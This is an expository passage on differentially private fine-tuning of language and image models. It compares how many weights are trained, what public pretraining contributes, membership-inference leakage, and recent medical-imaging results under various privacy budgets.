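In language models, the number of trained weights was a poor guide to private accuracy. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2, which has 125 million weights, to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with sentences that people wrote. At $\varepsilon = 8$, full fine-tuning scored 63.2 and LoRA, with about 0.15 million trainable weights, scored 63.4, even though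 the noise vector was about 29 times longer under full fine-tuning. Training only the top two blocks and freezing the rest scored 26.9, barely above the 24.2 from training the network from scratch. Larger pretrained models also did better than smaller ones at the same privacy budget.

The length of the noise is a misleading guide to its effect on the loss, because random noise is spread over all directions and the loss barely changes along most of them. If the noise in an update has standard deviation $s$ per weight, it raises the expected loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the loss's curvatures over all directions. Adding a million weights along which the loss is flat makes the noise longer but doesn't increase the expected loss.

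Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, proposed a related explanation, that the useful gradients lie almost entirely in a few directions. For convex problems, the classical worst-case error grows with $\sqrt{p}$. They proved that this error need not depend on $p$ if the part of the gradient outside the best $k$ directions shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{k}$.

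They then collected 2,000 gradients while fine-tuning about 7 million weights of a language model to classify the sentiment of sentences. When they repeated the training with each gradient projected onto the 100 main directions of those collected, and with noise still added in all 7 million dimensions, accuracy was as good as before, so the useful signal fits in 100 dimensions. Noise in the other dimensions can't have done much harm, since the private model reached about 90% accuracy and the non-private one 92%. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully validate their condition, and they tested only text models.

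### Private training with few images

Tobaben and colleagues repeated their comparison of head-only training, FiLM and full fine-tuning under differential privacy. On the 19 tasks with 1,000 images each, full fine-tuning had the highest average accuracy without privacy and the lowest with it. FiLM and head-only training were close, with FiLM ahead in most cases. At $\varepsilon = 1$, head-only training was the most accurate on several tasks. FiLM's advantage grew with looser privacy guarantees and on tasks where transfer was harder.

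They take FiLM's good results as evidence that the number of trained weights hardly matters. That seems too generous, because in the running example FiLM makes the noise vector only 3% longer than head-only training does. The poor results of full fine-tuning are more informative, and they suggest that the number of trained weights does matter.

Differential privacy also greatly increases the amount of data a model needs. Starting from 5 or 10 images per class, matching non-private accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$ took about 20 times as many images with head-only training and 35 times as many with full fine-tuning. At $\varepsilon = 8$ it took four to eight times as many. In the 10-shot example, $\varepsilon = 1$ would raise the requirement from 1,000 images to roughly 20,000 for the head and 35,000 for the whole network. These multipliers are averages over datasets and networks, interpolated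 between the dataset sizes tested. If each method is compared with its own non-private accuracy, head-only training also has an easier target on difficult tasks.

Private training can work on small datasets when the task is easy. With 100 images per class, the best method exceeded 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 1$, but accuracy on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, was just over 20% at $\varepsilon = 2$. Full fine-tuning without privacy reached 91.2% on SVHN.

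The protection was large when Tobaben and colleagues ran the likelihood-ratio attack on ResNet-50s adapted to CIFAR-100 with FiLM, using 10 images per class. The limits in the last column come from the inequality above with $\delta = 1/1{,}000$, the value they used.

| False positive rate | Members found, no privacy | Members found, $\varepsilon = 2$ | Most that $\varepsilon = 2$ allows |
|---|---|---|---|
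| 0.1% | 52.5% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 78.8% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Freezing made little difference to leakage here, since head-only and FiLM models were about equally hard to attack at the same $\varepsilon$. However, accuracy under differential privacy was poor with 10 or fewer images per class, so these models had learned little that an attacker could detect.

The guarantee is also weaker than one would expect from $\varepsilon = 2$. A $\delta$ of one over the number of images is loose, because a procedure that published one training image at random would satisfy it, and researchers more often choose a much smaller value. The stated $\varepsilon$ also leaves out the privacy lost in choosing settings such as the learning rate, which takes several training runs on the same private images.

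### The pretraining data has no protection

Private fine-tuning protects only the target dataset, so Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, object to calling the resulting models private. They describe a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The model can still complete a real person's phone number, because GPT-2 memorised it from a web page during pretraining. The person put the number online for another purpose and would be unlikely to accept that the model had kept it private. The attacks that recover pretraining images through a new head show that image classifiers have the same problem.

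Accuracy depends heavily on this pretraining. Tramèr and colleagues report that the best private model trained from scratch on ImageNet reached 39.4% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 8$. A model pretrained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% at the much stricter $\varepsilon = 1$.

They also argue that such results overstate what private learning can do. Every class in CIFAR-10 is also a class in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained to recognise cats and aeroplanes. CLIP classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without any training on CIFAR-10, which amounts to $\varepsilon = 0$. Hospital scans, by contrast, may have little in common with anything on the web. Their last concern is that the most accurate pretrained models are too large to run on a phone or laptop, so users have to send their own private data to a company's servers.

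One reply is that the public can learn what the guarantee covers. Tramèr and colleagues doubt this, since people already find differential privacy hard to understand even without two classes of data. Another reply is a later study in which Berrada and colleagues pretrained on web images, privately fine-tuned on chest X-rays, and came close to the best non-private results. Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence that public pretraining can help on sensitive tasks, but point out that the study did not train a private model from scratch for comparison.

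A more complete solution is to make the pretraining private too. *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning* (2024) trains a general image encoder this way and reports better results than earlier privately trained encoders. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, measured the effect of private pretraining on chest X-rays. They pretrained a network on 153,255 X-rays from one hospital dataset, once without differential privacy and once with $\varepsilon = 7.93$, then privately fine-tuned it on five other datasets. Private pretraining lowered the average AUC by about 5 points, but the privately pretrained network still beat one pretrained on ImageNet in all 20 private comparisons, and one pretrained with DINOv3 in 18.

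### Private image models in 2025 and 2026

Recent results disagree about how many layers to freeze. Mokhtari and colleagues privately adapted a wide ResNet, pretrained on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, to EyePACS, a set of 35,126 retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. They report these AUCs:

| Privacy budget | Head only | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | 67.7 | 69.3 |
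| $\varepsilon = 3$ | 68.7 | 79.2 |
| $\varepsilon = 8$ | 69.1 | 80.8 |
| No privacy | 73.2 | 83.6 |

The frozen features were poor for retinas even without privacy, so loosening the privacy budget hardly helped when only the head was trained, while full fine-tuning improved by 10 points between $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 3$. Pretraining clearly helped, since the same network reached only 57.7 at $\varepsilon = 8$ when trained from scratch. But on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, a linear classifier on hand-designed features did better at $\varepsilon = 1$ than one on pretrained features.

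Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found the opposite pattern on chest X-rays. At $\varepsilon \le 1$ and $\varepsilon \le 6$, head-only training beat full fine-tuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, and LoRA beat full fine-tuning in 11. All the exceptions started from random weights rather than pretrained ones. The best model at $\varepsilon \le 1$ combined pretraining on X-rays with LoRA. On a dataset with 12,000 training images, its AUC was 92.5, compared with 90.5 for private full fine-tuning and 94.3 for non-private full fine-tuning. However, the pretrained head had already been trained on the same five diagnoses, an advantage that may not be available for new classes.

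The amount of data doesn't explain the disagreement, because EyePACS is larger than one of the two X-ray datasets and smaller than the other. The clipping bound may explain some of it. Rehn and colleagues found that full fine-tuning needs a much larger bound than training a few weights, because each image's gradient is longer when it covers the whole network. Many studies fix the bound at 1, which could put full fine-tuning at a disadvantage.

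An owner can also use LP-FT, which trains the head first and then the whole network, and divide the privacy budget between the two stages. Ke, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning*, derived a curve for choosing the split. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (2023) reports that using the whole budget on the head is competitive when the budget is small, but that a split does better otherwise. *Fine-Tuning with Differential Privacy Necessitates an Additional Hyperparameter Search* (2022) recommends tuning only the first and last layers.

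With enough images, private fine-tuning now loses little accuracy on easy tasks. Rehn and colleagues used FiLM and reached 84.7% on the full CIFAR-100 training set at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 78.6% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. On SUN397, which has about 220 images per class on average, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 43.0%.

The choice of pretraining data matters more than the choice of layers in the X-ray experiments. At $\varepsilon \le 1$, pretraining on X-rays instead of ImageNet raised the average AUC by 15.3 points, compared with 2.6 points without privacy. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) includes this choice in private training, using 10% of the private images to find a good mixture of public datasets for pretraining and the rest for fine-tuning. The two groups of images don't overlap, so their privacy losses aren't added together.
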